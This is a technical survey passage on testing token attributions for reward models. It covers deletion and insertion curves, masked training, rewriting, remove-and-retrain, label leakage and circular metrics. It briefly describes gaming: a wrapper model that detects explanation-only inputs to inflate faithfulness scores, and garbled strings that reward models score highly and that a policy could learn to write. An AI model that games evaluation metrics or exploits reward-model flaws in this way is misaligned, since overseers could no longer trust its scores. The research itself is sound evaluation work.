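| Change to the response | Error-blind scorer | Error-aware scorer |
|---|---|---|
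| Remove B | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Correct B | 0 | +3.0 |

Removing the sentence measures the effect of everything in it on the score, whereas correcting it isolates the effect of the error. Only the correction shows directly that the error doesn't affect the error-blind scorer's output.

### How reward models score fragments

The least natural inputs come at the start of an insertion curve, where the response consists of one or two tokens. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every possible one-token response on ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the models' vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Two of the models, both from the same developer, gave these scores:

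| Reward model | Highest | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 4.6 ("LOVE") | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 3.4 ("freedom") | −6.8 | −11.4 (a code fragment) |

The first value of an insertion curve can therefore vary by more than 14 points depending on which token comes first, even with a prompt that asks for a single word. Many of the second model's lowest-ranked tokens are fragments of computer code. In a response about programming, the most important token might well be part of a function name. The insertion curve could then start very low even if the attribution is correct, because a token that is essential in context can be a terrible response by itself.

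Word frequency also affects these scores. After accounting for how positive or negative each word is, Christian and colleagues found that more common words scored significantly higher in five of the ten models, and in eight when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. They suspect that this preference comes from the pretrained language models. If so, a fragment's score partly reflects what the model learned before it saw any human comparisons, which is a clear case of the influence that Hase and colleagues warn about.

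Reward models don't always penalize broken text. Christian and colleagues used an automated search to find short strings that GRM-Gemma2-2B scores highly. When the prompt asked for one word, "LIFE" with a full stop and stray asterisks scored 9.4, about twice as much as the best single token. When the prompt dropped that requirement, a garbled string beginning "Ultimate answer & undervalued" scored 9.7. Such strings are rare, since finding them took an automated search, but they show that broken text can raise the score as well as lower it. An evaluator therefore can't correct for broken text by assuming a fixed deduction.

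These findings favor tests that leave most of the response in place. In a 200-token response, comprehensiveness at cut-offs of up to 20% keeps at least 160 tokens, while sufficiency at the same cut-offs keeps at most 40. Every point on a curve counts about equally towards the area under it, so a tenth of the insertion area comes from responses of 20 tokens or fewer, and the same is true of the end of a deletion curve. Leaving most of the text in place is not a complete safeguard, though, because the comprehensiveness scores that fell sharply on BoolQ came from inputs that kept at least half of their tokens.

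### Training the model to read gaps

A more thorough remedy is to train the model on inputs with masked tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. They left half of the examples in each training batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, between 0 and 100%, in each of the others. Accuracy on complete inputs did not fall. Training took roughly twice as many passes over the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to converge on synthetic tasks.

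The researchers tested in two ways whether the models could handle masked tokens. First, they masked every token, which left only the length of the text. A sensible classifier should then do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Classifiers trained with masks met this standard, but those with ordinary training did not. Second, they used a statistical test to compare the network's internal states on masked test inputs with its states on masked validation data. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking, where the researchers attribute the failures to the test.

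These models let the researchers compare attributions with less concern about strange inputs. On film-review sentiment, they ranked tokens by the effect of masking each one alone, then measured the area by which the resulting performance curve fell below the curve for random masking. This area was 51.6% for signed effects and 16.6% for absolute ones. The result supports using signed rankings for reward models, although the researchers note that the comparison may be unfair because only signed attributions can push a classifier towards the opposite label.

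RoBERTa learned its mask token in pretraining, so the method can't be applied directly to reward models built on ordinary language models. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest teaching such models a mask token by hiding random input tokens during training. They also mention telling an instruction-following model that a marker such as "REDACTED" stands for missing text. They leave this work to others and expect it to be harder.

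If a developer always masks both responses in a pair at the same rate during preference training, any term in the score that depends only on that rate cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss then doesn't determine how a half-masked response should score compared with a complete one, which is the comparison a deletion curve makes. To fix this, the developer could mask the two responses at different rates and keep the labeler's original choice as the label. The score of a partly masked response would then estimate, from the visible part, how the complete response would compare with others.

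Training with masks also produces a new model. If the developer keeps using the old one, the test results apply to the wrong model. Retraining after removal has the same problem. The extra training is easier to justify for a reward model that is still in development, because the version trained with masks can be the one deployed.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues turn this remedy into a requirement. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the attribution correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, such as removing a token, to within a tolerance ξ:

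|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δ is the observed change in the model's output and Δ̂ is the change that the attribution predicts. Validity means that the model trained on such altered inputs, or that its training explicitly prepared it for them. Agreement is stricter than a deletion curve, which depends only on the ranking of the tokens.

An attribution can meet the agreement condition without being valid. With the scorer that subtracts 1.5 for gaps, removing B from the response eliminates B's penalty of 2.0 but leaves a gap, so the score rises by only 0.5. An attribution that gives B −0.5 predicts this change exactly but understates B's true penalty.

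Their own language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to generate text by filling in masked positions, so its mask token does mean that information is missing. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It is not a reward model, and the mask token could lose this meaning if it were turned into one. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar consider it likely that a model forgets its mask token during ordinary fine-tuning, so the preference training would have to include masks too.

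A strict validity requirement rules out most token-removal tests on existing reward models, though perhaps not the removal of whole sentences. This is too strict for some purposes, because how a reward model scores strange text is a real property of the model, and it matters if a policy learns to write such text to get high rewards. But these scores are poor evidence of what the model rewards in an ordinary response.

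### Rewriting instead of deleting

The remaining option is to change the response while keeping it fluent. Jiang and colleagues use GPT-4o for this rather than randomly replacing characters, tokens or words, because they want the altered responses to be grammatical and meaningful. They give it a list of 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the response around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. If the reward model's preference flips, the attribute was important to the comparison.

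They tested this on three reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters and 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. The table shows how often at least one rewrite of each response flipped the preference.

| Dataset | Rewrites guided by attributes | Unguided rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69% | 22% |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 (longer responses) | 33% | 4% |

Much of the difference is by design, because the unguided rewrites weren't meant to oppose the model's preference. Even with guidance, most comparisons on HelpSteer2 lacked a flip for at least one response. The method can still reveal things that deletion can't, such as whether a reward model penalizes a falsehood. One model preferred a response that declined to help with betting on dog fights, and adding incorrect information to that response raised its score, though this is only one example from a small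 model.

A fixed list of attributes can miss what a model rewards. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to read a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response and propose specific reasons for the difference, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." A reason passes the add test if writing the behavior into the lower-scoring response raises its score, and it passes the remove test if taking the behavior out of the higher-scoring response lowers its score. The explainer then trains on which of its reasons passed both tests. The table gives success rates for one reward model, FsfairX, on 300 new pairs with three reasons each.

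| Source of the reasons | Add (%) | Remove (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes of Jiang and colleagues | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| Trained explainer (Qwen3-4B) | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |

Across three reward models and three explainers, the trained versions passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time. A change of any size in the right direction counts as a success. If rewrites moved scores up or down at random, each test would succeed about half the time, so the trained explainer's 65% is a modest result. The 27% for fixed attributes is well below chance, which suggests that wrong predictions don't explain all the failures. Some may be reasons that a preliminary check rejected because they did not distinguish the two responses.

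Rewrites also rarely change just one thing. He et al. had two language models rate the quality of the rewrites, including whether unrelated content stayed the same, and the average ratings were above 9 out of 10. Yet several of the paper's examples contain side effects. To test whether a reward model gives higher scores to responses that start with a direct answer, He et al. added "No—cattle cannot fly" before a confused response that refers to cattle having wings. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit also supplied a clear, correct answer, which may matter more than its position.

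Another example tests whether the model rewards asking which type of wave the user means. In the add test, replacing an irrelevant question about the moon with the clarifying question raised the score by 2.5. In the remove test, deleting a closing sentence that invited the user to specify the type lowered the score by only 0.3. The two responses differ in other ways, but much of the larger change could have come from losing the irrelevant question. He et al. cite an earlier method by Reber et al. that corrects for the side effects of rewriting with a second rewrite. The second rewrite reverses the original change, so that both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter.

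Rewriting also can't score individual tokens or confirm a ranking of them when the reason being tested, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process", applies to a whole response. Some swaps are small enough to avoid this problem. Changing "90" to "100" alters only one number and keeps the sentence fluent, but someone must already know which number is wrong and what the correct one is.

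## Removing tokens and retraining the reward model

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deals with out-of-distribution inputs by training a new model on them. An evaluator removes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures the drop in accuracy. If accuracy drops more than it does when random features are removed, the attribution has identified informative features. ROAR adapts easily to preference pairs, but nobody seems to have published a ROAR test of a reward model's attributions. Such a test would reveal less about the reward model than one might expect, because it would measure how much preference information the removed tokens held in the data.

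### Results on images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They train a classifier, compute an attribution for every training and test image, and replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average color. They then train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and test it on the altered test images. They repeat this retraining and testing five times for each attribution method and percentage. Their controls are a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the classifier.

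The random ranking shows why retraining matters. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, the original classifier was 76.7% accurate. When a random 90% of each image's pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on such images reached 63.5%. Missing information therefore explains only about 13 of the 76 points lost. The table gives accuracy after retraining, and lower accuracy means a better attribution.

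| Ranking | 50% of pixels removed | 90% of pixels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 39.2 | 10.4 |

Gradients and integrated gradients do worse than chance. Two other methods do far better. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squared gradients and the other takes their variance.

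Part of their advantage may come from the shape of what they remove. Hooker and colleagues note that these two methods seem to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, used a dataset of bird photographs to test how much shape matters. Accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random but 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same size, although neither choice uses any knowledge of the classifier. They also blurred existing attributions. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

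They did not test text, but the same could happen there. Masking ten tokens in a row probably removes more information than masking ten scattered ones, which are easier to guess from their neighbors. A random control for text should therefore mask runs of the same lengths as the attribution-based mask does.

### Repeated information in text

ROAR can fail to recognize a correct attribution if the data are redundant. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a retrained classifier can still recognize a positive review. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address this with Recursive ROAR in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, compute new attributions from the retrained model, and repeat until every token is masked. Once "great" is masked, a good attribution should rank "liked" highly, so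 that the next round masks it too.

They summarize the resulting accuracy curve as a relative area between curves (RACU):

RACU = (area between the random curve and the attribution's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked).

A score of 0 means the attribution did no better than random masking, and a negative score means it did worse. Integrated gradients scored 57% on SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, with the language model RoBERTa, but −14% with an older kind of network. On a synthetic question-answering task, they scored −28% even with RoBERTa. No method was consistently best across the eight datasets, so results from text classifiers are a poor guide to which attribution method suits a reward model.

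The recursive version made the most difference on hospital records, which are repetitive and average about 2,200 tokens. Simple gradients beat random masking on these records only when the attributions were recomputed. Long responses to a user's question may well be similarly repetitive.

### Masks that reveal the label

The pattern of removed features can reveal the correct label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so the removed pixels are on the same side, and a retrained classifier can predict the label from where pixels are missing. They also trained a classifier on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with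 85% for full images.

They describe the problem with mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a label C, a mask M and a masked input x′,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side largely determines the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining features, which ROAR should measure. The second is the information that the mask alone reveals, and the third offsets it only if the mask is hard to recognize in x′. A mask token shows exactly where text is missing, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the information from the mask.

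For images, Rong and colleagues replace the removed pixels with a noisy average of the surrounding ones, which makes the removal hard to detect. Rankings of attribution methods then hardly depend on retraining, so their method, ROAD, skips it and takes about 1% as long. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD to guard against leakage. Words have no such average, and replacing removed words with text from a language model would add new content.

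Madsen, Meade and colleagues describe another leak, which comes from explaining the correct label. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and an attribution ranks it highly only in those. Masking then removes "and" from the positive reviews, so any "and" that remains marks a review as negative. Both leaks raise accuracy after retraining, which makes an attribution look worse than it is.

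### The procedure for preference pairs

Adapted to a reward model, ROAR has six steps.

1. Train a reward model on preference pairs, holding some pairs back for testing.
2. Compute token attributions for both responses in every pair, including the held-out pairs.
3. In each response, mask the k% of tokens with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs. Leave the prompt intact.
4. Train a new reward model on the masked pairs, using the original labels and the same pretrained language model as a starting point.
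5. Measure its pairwise accuracy on the masked held-out pairs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with random tokens masked, and repeat everything from step 3 with other random seeds.

Unlike the experiments of Wu and colleagues, which trained policies on the attributions, this procedure never uses the attributions as rewards.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half correct, which is useful here because two fully masked responses of equal length are identical and should give an accuracy of 50%. The visible prompt can't raise this accuracy because both responses share it. On SNLI, by contrast, RoBERTa was still 71% accurate when one sentence of each pair was fully masked, because the other sentence was informative by itself.

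Step 3 ignores signs because a penalized token helps the model order a pair of responses as much as a rewarded one does. If an evaluator ranked the error-aware scorer's units by signed credit, the false sentence would be removed last, and until then the retrained model could use it to recognize the worse response.

The number of masks can reveal which response was preferred. If an evaluator masked every token whose credit exceeded a fixed threshold, preferred responses would usually contain more masks, because the original model tends to give them more credit. Masking a fixed percentage of each response's tokens avoids this. The longer response still gets more masks, but this also happens with random masking.

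The positions of the masks are harder to control. Suppose the original model's score depends strongly on refusals, and many rejected responses begin with one. The masks would then cluster at the start of rejected responses and fall elsewhere in preferred ones. A new model could learn to penalize masks at the start even though the refusals themselves are hidden. To check for this, an evaluator can replace every visible token with the same neutral symbol and train a reward model on the result. If this model orders pairs better than one trained the same way on randomly placed masks, the mask positions carry information about which response was preferred.

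Using the label to choose the masks would cause a worse leak. *GANMEX* (2020) applies ROAR to pairs of image classes and chooses which pixels to remove according to each image's true class. The equivalent for preferences would be to mask tokens with positive credit in the preferred response and tokens with negative credit in the rejected one. Polite phrases that the model rewards would then disappear from preferred responses and remain in rejected ones, so a retrained model could learn that politeness marks the worse response. The procedure above applies the same rule to both responses and doesn't need the label.

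### The cost

With five masking levels, four attribution methods plus random masking, and three seeds, the test requires 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 retrained reward models. Using five seeds, as in the original image experiments, would raise this to 125. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 image classifiers for a similar design, and used CIFAR-10 because retraining that many models on ImageNet was impractical.

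The evaluator also needs attributions for the whole training set, which means 160,000 responses for a dataset of 80,000 pairs. Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider ROAR infeasible for attribution methods that need as much computation as SHAP. Ordinary ROAR starts from one original reward model and computes attributions for the dataset four times, once per method. Recursive ROAR recomputes them for each method and seed after each of the first four levels, for a total of 52 times. It also has to train the levels one after another, because each depends on the model before it.

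### What a fall in accuracy means

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* describes ROAR more cautiously, as an indication of how well a method identifies the key features of a dataset. When cues are redundant, those features can differ greatly from the ones the original model uses.

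Suppose every response in a preference dataset has ten units. Preferred responses open with "Good question." and close with "Hope that helps." Rejected responses open with "Obviously." and close with "Look it up." The eight units in between contain no information about the preference. The original reward model has learned only from the openings. It gives 1.0 for the polite opening and −1.0 for the rude one, and ignores the closings. The correct attribution is therefore nonzero only at the opening, and the masks fall in the same place in both responses. If masks themselves don't affect the score, the accuracies are as follows.

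| Masked units | Original model (%) | Retrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Opening | 50 | 100 |
| Closing | 100 | 100 |
| Opening and closing | 50 | 50 |

When the opening is masked, the original model can no longer order the pairs, but a retrained model learns to use the closing instead and loses no accuracy. At a masking level of 10%, ROAR can't distinguish the correct attribution from random masking. At 20%, it scores a wrong attribution above the correct one. The correct attribution gives nine units a score of zero, so the second mask falls on one of them by chance, and accuracy stays above 99%. If an attribution wrongly credited the closing as well, both cues would be masked and accuracy would fall to 50%.

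Recursive ROAR would also bring the correct attribution down to 50%, because the second reward model relies on the closing, which the next round masks. But the original model never used the closing, so this tests the second model's attribution. Song and colleagues prove more generally that an attribution containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than an informative one.

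A fall to 50% accuracy also doesn't prove that the remaining text is uninformative, since the new model may have failed to learn from it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes SNLI examples that models got wrong when given only one of the two sentences. Adding a single word from the other sentence was enough to solve 15% of them.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar object to retraining for similar reasons, and run the recursive test on a single classifier trained with random masks. A reward model trained this way could replace all 75 retrained models, and the results would apply to the model being tested. It would be less likely to predict the preference from mask positions, because its training masks were random. Pairwise accuracy compares only responses masked at the same rate, so the undetermined offset between masking rates doesn't affect it.

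### Reward models trained on shortened responses

The closest experiment on preference data shortened responses by position, without using attributions. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on only the beginning of each response, then measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
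|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Removing the second half of each response barely lowered accuracy on any dataset, and on RLHFlow it raised accuracy by six points. Qi and colleagues conclude that the preference signal is concentrated in the early tokens. The results could be explained equally well if both halves carried the same signal, since the second half might then have trained an equally good reward model. They did not train on the second half or on a random half, either of which would help distinguish the two explanations.

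Some evidence suggests that the beginning of a response overlaps with the rest. *InCo-DPO* (2025) scored responses with ArmoRM and found a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and that of the full response. Some of the responses were no longer than 100 tokens, which raises the correlation. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains a reward model on partial responses, but uses it to guide a language model as it generates text.

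Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback's ratings for truthfulness. The model trained on full responses predicted the preferred response 85% of the time, and the model trained on only the first fifth of each response did so 81% of the time. The second model can't have learned from errors in the other four-fifths, so unless most errors come early, it must have relied largely on other cues that correlate with truthfulness ratings. An attribution could correctly identify those cues without pointing to any false statement.

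## Circular tests, missing controls and metrics that disagree

A deletion test removes tokens from a response and rescores it. Some attribution methods calculate their credits in the same way, so the test favors them over methods based on attention or gradients. Which method scores best also depends on the test used. Without suitable controls, an attribution can score well for reasons largely unrelated to what the reward model relies on, such as the length or position of the removed text.

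### Tests that repeat the attribution method

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, gives each token the drop in score when that token alone is removed. Removing one token is also the first step of a deletion curve. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that every deletion test is therefore itself an attribution method, and that it measures how similar two methods are instead of how faithful either one is. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves that occlusion gets the best possible result on two tests. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes a classifier's prediction. The other correlates the attributions with the drops from removing each word alone, which are the same numbers that occlusion uses as its attributions.

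Shapley values are averages over many combinations of missing tokens. If the missing tokens are replaced in the same way as in a deletion curve, the Shapley calculation includes every score on that curve. Attention weights and gradients are computed from the complete response and include none of those scores.

Ju and colleagues showed how much the choice of replacement matters by changing 20% of the words in each sentence given to a sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over the words that the language model BERT predicts are likely in its place, and HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding.

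| Test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, top words deleted (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| AOPC, top words replaced by BERT (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Deletion area, top words deleted (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Deletion area, top words replaced by BERT (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| AOPC variant, lowest-ranked words padded (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

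Each method scores best when the test resembles its own procedure. The last test differs from the others in more than the replacement, because it pads the least important words instead of the most important ones. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare attribution methods. The results also fit a milder conclusion, that a developer can run the test with several replacements and trust only the differences that appear with all of them.

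Each of the reward redistribution methods would also have a test that favors it. A test that inserts blanks would favor the Shapley values of Cao and colleagues, and one that inserts padding tokens would favor the estimates of Wu and colleagues. The prefix differences of Li and colleagues predict exactly how cutting off the end of a response changes the reward.

If a metric defines the quality of an explanation, one can search for the ranking that scores best on it. Zhou and Shah used this circularity to search for rankings that maximize the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over every step of removal. They tested this on a sentiment classifier with sentences averaging 19 words.

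| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Removing top word flips prediction (%) | Words removed before a flip (%, lower is better) | Correlation with single removals | Correlation along insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5 | 54.5 | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9 | 39.6 | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 0.527 | 0.342 |
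| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4 | 40.6 | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4 | 72.3 | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Occlusion leads on both tests that remove one word at a time, but falls slightly behind integrated gradients on comprehensiveness. LIME and SHAP, which remove many words at once, do best on comprehensiveness among the ordinary methods. The advantage from circularity therefore seems to depend on the method and the test removing similar amounts of text, as well as using the same replacement.

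The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence at its most thorough setting, slightly less than LIME. Zhou and Shah see no reason to use another method if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure quality. They explain that the search is possible because a deletion test uses only the model's own outputs, which an attribution method can also obtain. A classifier, by contrast, doesn't have the correct labels used to test its predictions.

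They then trained classifiers on data with planted cues, so they knew which words mattered. When the cue was a pattern of common words such as "a" and "the", the search recovered 60% of the relevant words, compared with 65% for SHAP and 63% for LIME. The search had beaten both on comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the ordinary classifier.

### Better scores from the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the metric scores by changing the model but not the explanations. They put a classifier inside a wrapper that first detects whether an input is a complete text, an explanation by itself, or a text without its explanation. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. The wrapper gives the predicted class full confidence when the input is only the explanation,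 and zero confidence when the explanation has been removed. The table gives comprehensiveness on film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the explanation.

| Explanation | Original classifier | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random explanations score higher with the wrapper than any real method does without it. The wrapper also reverses the ranking of the three real methods, probably because it detects some methods' removals more easily than others.

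A classifier's comprehensiveness can't exceed its confidence in the full text, but comprehensiveness computed from a reward score has no such limit. If a wrapper around the error-blind scorer gave −100 to every response that lacked its top-ranked unit, the comprehensiveness of C, the correct sentence on altitude, would rise from 2.0 to 104. This matters little to a developer who compares attribution methods on one fixed reward model, but it matters more when someone presents a new reward model as easier to explain or trains one to do well on these metrics.

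EVAL-X, another test, measures how well a separate model predicts the label from an explanation alone. That model is trained on randomly masked text, so incomplete inputs resemble its training data. Hsia and colleagues still reached optimal results with explanations that merely encode the label. A simple code would select a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

### A falsehood stated twice

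Repeated text can make two reasonable attributions disagree even when nobody is trying to exploit the test. Suppose a response contains two copies of a false sentence, a correct sentence and an off-topic remark. The scorer subtracts 2 if either copy is present, adds 3 for the correct sentence and subtracts 0.5 for the remark, so the response scores 0.5. An empty response scores 0. Removing one copy leaves the score unchanged because the other still incurs the penalty, but removing both raises the score by 2.

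| Unit | Occlusion | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| First copy of the falsehood | 0 | −1.0 |
| Second copy of the falsehood | 0 | −1.0 |
| Off-topic remark | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Occlusion correctly gives the effect of each single removal, but it makes the falsehood look harmless. Shapley values add up to the score and penalize both copies, but they wrongly imply that removing one copy would raise the score by 1. No attribution can both match the single-removal effects and add up to the score here, because those effects total 2.5 and the score is 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a more general proof, by Bilodeau and colleagues, that no method can satisfy linearity, completeness and a faithfulness-style criterion together.

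| Test | Occlusion | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with single removals (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top unit (higher is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sufficiency of the top unit (lower is better) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Negative comprehensiveness, one unit (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Negative comprehensiveness, up to two units (higher is better) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Deletion area in raw score units (lower is better) | −1.31 | −1.56 |
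| Insertion area in raw score units (higher is better) | 1.31 | 1.56 |

Occlusion scores better than Shapley values when the test removes one unit, but worse when it removes both copies of the falsehood. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the top unit can't distinguish the two methods because both rank the correct sentence first. Remove-and-retrain, which masks the units with the largest credits regardless of sign, would favor Shapley values if falsehoods distinguished the rejected responses. Masking three of the four units by Shapley value hides both copies, but masking three by occlusion leaves one for the new model to learn from.

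Explanation infidelity, one of eight metrics that Shanklin and colleagues compare, uses the size of the credits as well as their order. It adds up the credits of the removed units, compares the sum with the actual drop in score, and averages the squared difference over many removals, so lower values are better.

| Units removed at once | Occlusion | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
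| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Different words can repeat the same point. In Zhou and Shah's example, a review calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", and removing any one of the adjectives leaves the prediction unchanged. Wu and colleagues estimate the effect of replacing one token at a time, so their method could also overlook a fault that a response repeats within one step. Li and colleagues' prefix differences would give −2 to the first copy of the falsehood and 0 to the second.

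Shapley values can mislead in the opposite situation, where an effect needs two causes together. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only together. Two other factors raise it by 3 and 2.5 independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a refusal letter that lists the two largest factors omits them, although correcting either one would help the applicant most. A reward model that penalizes two sentences for contradicting each other would create the same problem.

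### How far the metrics agree

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which two metrics produce conflicting rankings of four attribution methods on a one-line film review. LIME ranked best and occlusion worst by the share of words one must remove to change the prediction, but the two switched places when ranked by sufficiency.

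In Zhou and Shah's results, the disagreement extends beyond single examples. Among the five ordinary methods, LIME is best on three of their six metrics, occlusion on two and gradient size on one. Gradient size is last on the other five.

Chan, Kong and Liang also measured how often each metric rated a real attribution above a random one, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. Comprehensiveness did so about 76% of the time and sufficiency about 74%. The rate was only 8% to 10% for the test that checks whether removing the top word changes the prediction, largely because the prediction rarely changes for either attribution, so the two tie. Chan, Kong and Liang recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which need at most five runs of the model each.

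The comparison assumes that a real attribution is almost always more faithful than a random one. It is also partly circular, because two of the six methods that produced the real attributions, LIME and occlusion, work by removing words. A metric that also removes words may rate them highly because of this similarity. Telling real attributions from random ones is also easier than choosing between two real methods, which is what a developer usually wants to do.

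Metrics also disagree about explanations that models write in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to such explanations on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% depending on the model.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most conflicts between metrics, including the one between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, arise from what an explanation leaves unspecified. An attribution can also be read as a prediction of score changes, for example, and each metric tests only one possible interpretation. On this view, a developer should first decide how the attribution is meant to be interpreted. Someone who plans to delete one sentence needs accurate predictions for single removals. To find everything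 the model penalizes, a developer needs a test that can remove both copies of a repeated falsehood.

When two attribution methods disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking first that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then that they treat missing text the same way, and then how large their approximation errors are. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

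### Attribution and patching inside two reward models

Nadaf's reward-lens library allows a less circular comparison, because it computes attributions without changing the model. The internal state that the output layer converts into a score is a sum of outputs from the network's layers, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. Nadaf compared these contributions with the results of patching, which runs the model on the preferred response, replaces a component's activity with its activity on the rejected response, and measures how much the score changes.

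Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM each have 64 components: an attention part and a feed-forward part in each of 32 layers. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect. Each row uses only one preference pair.

| Preference pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
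| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

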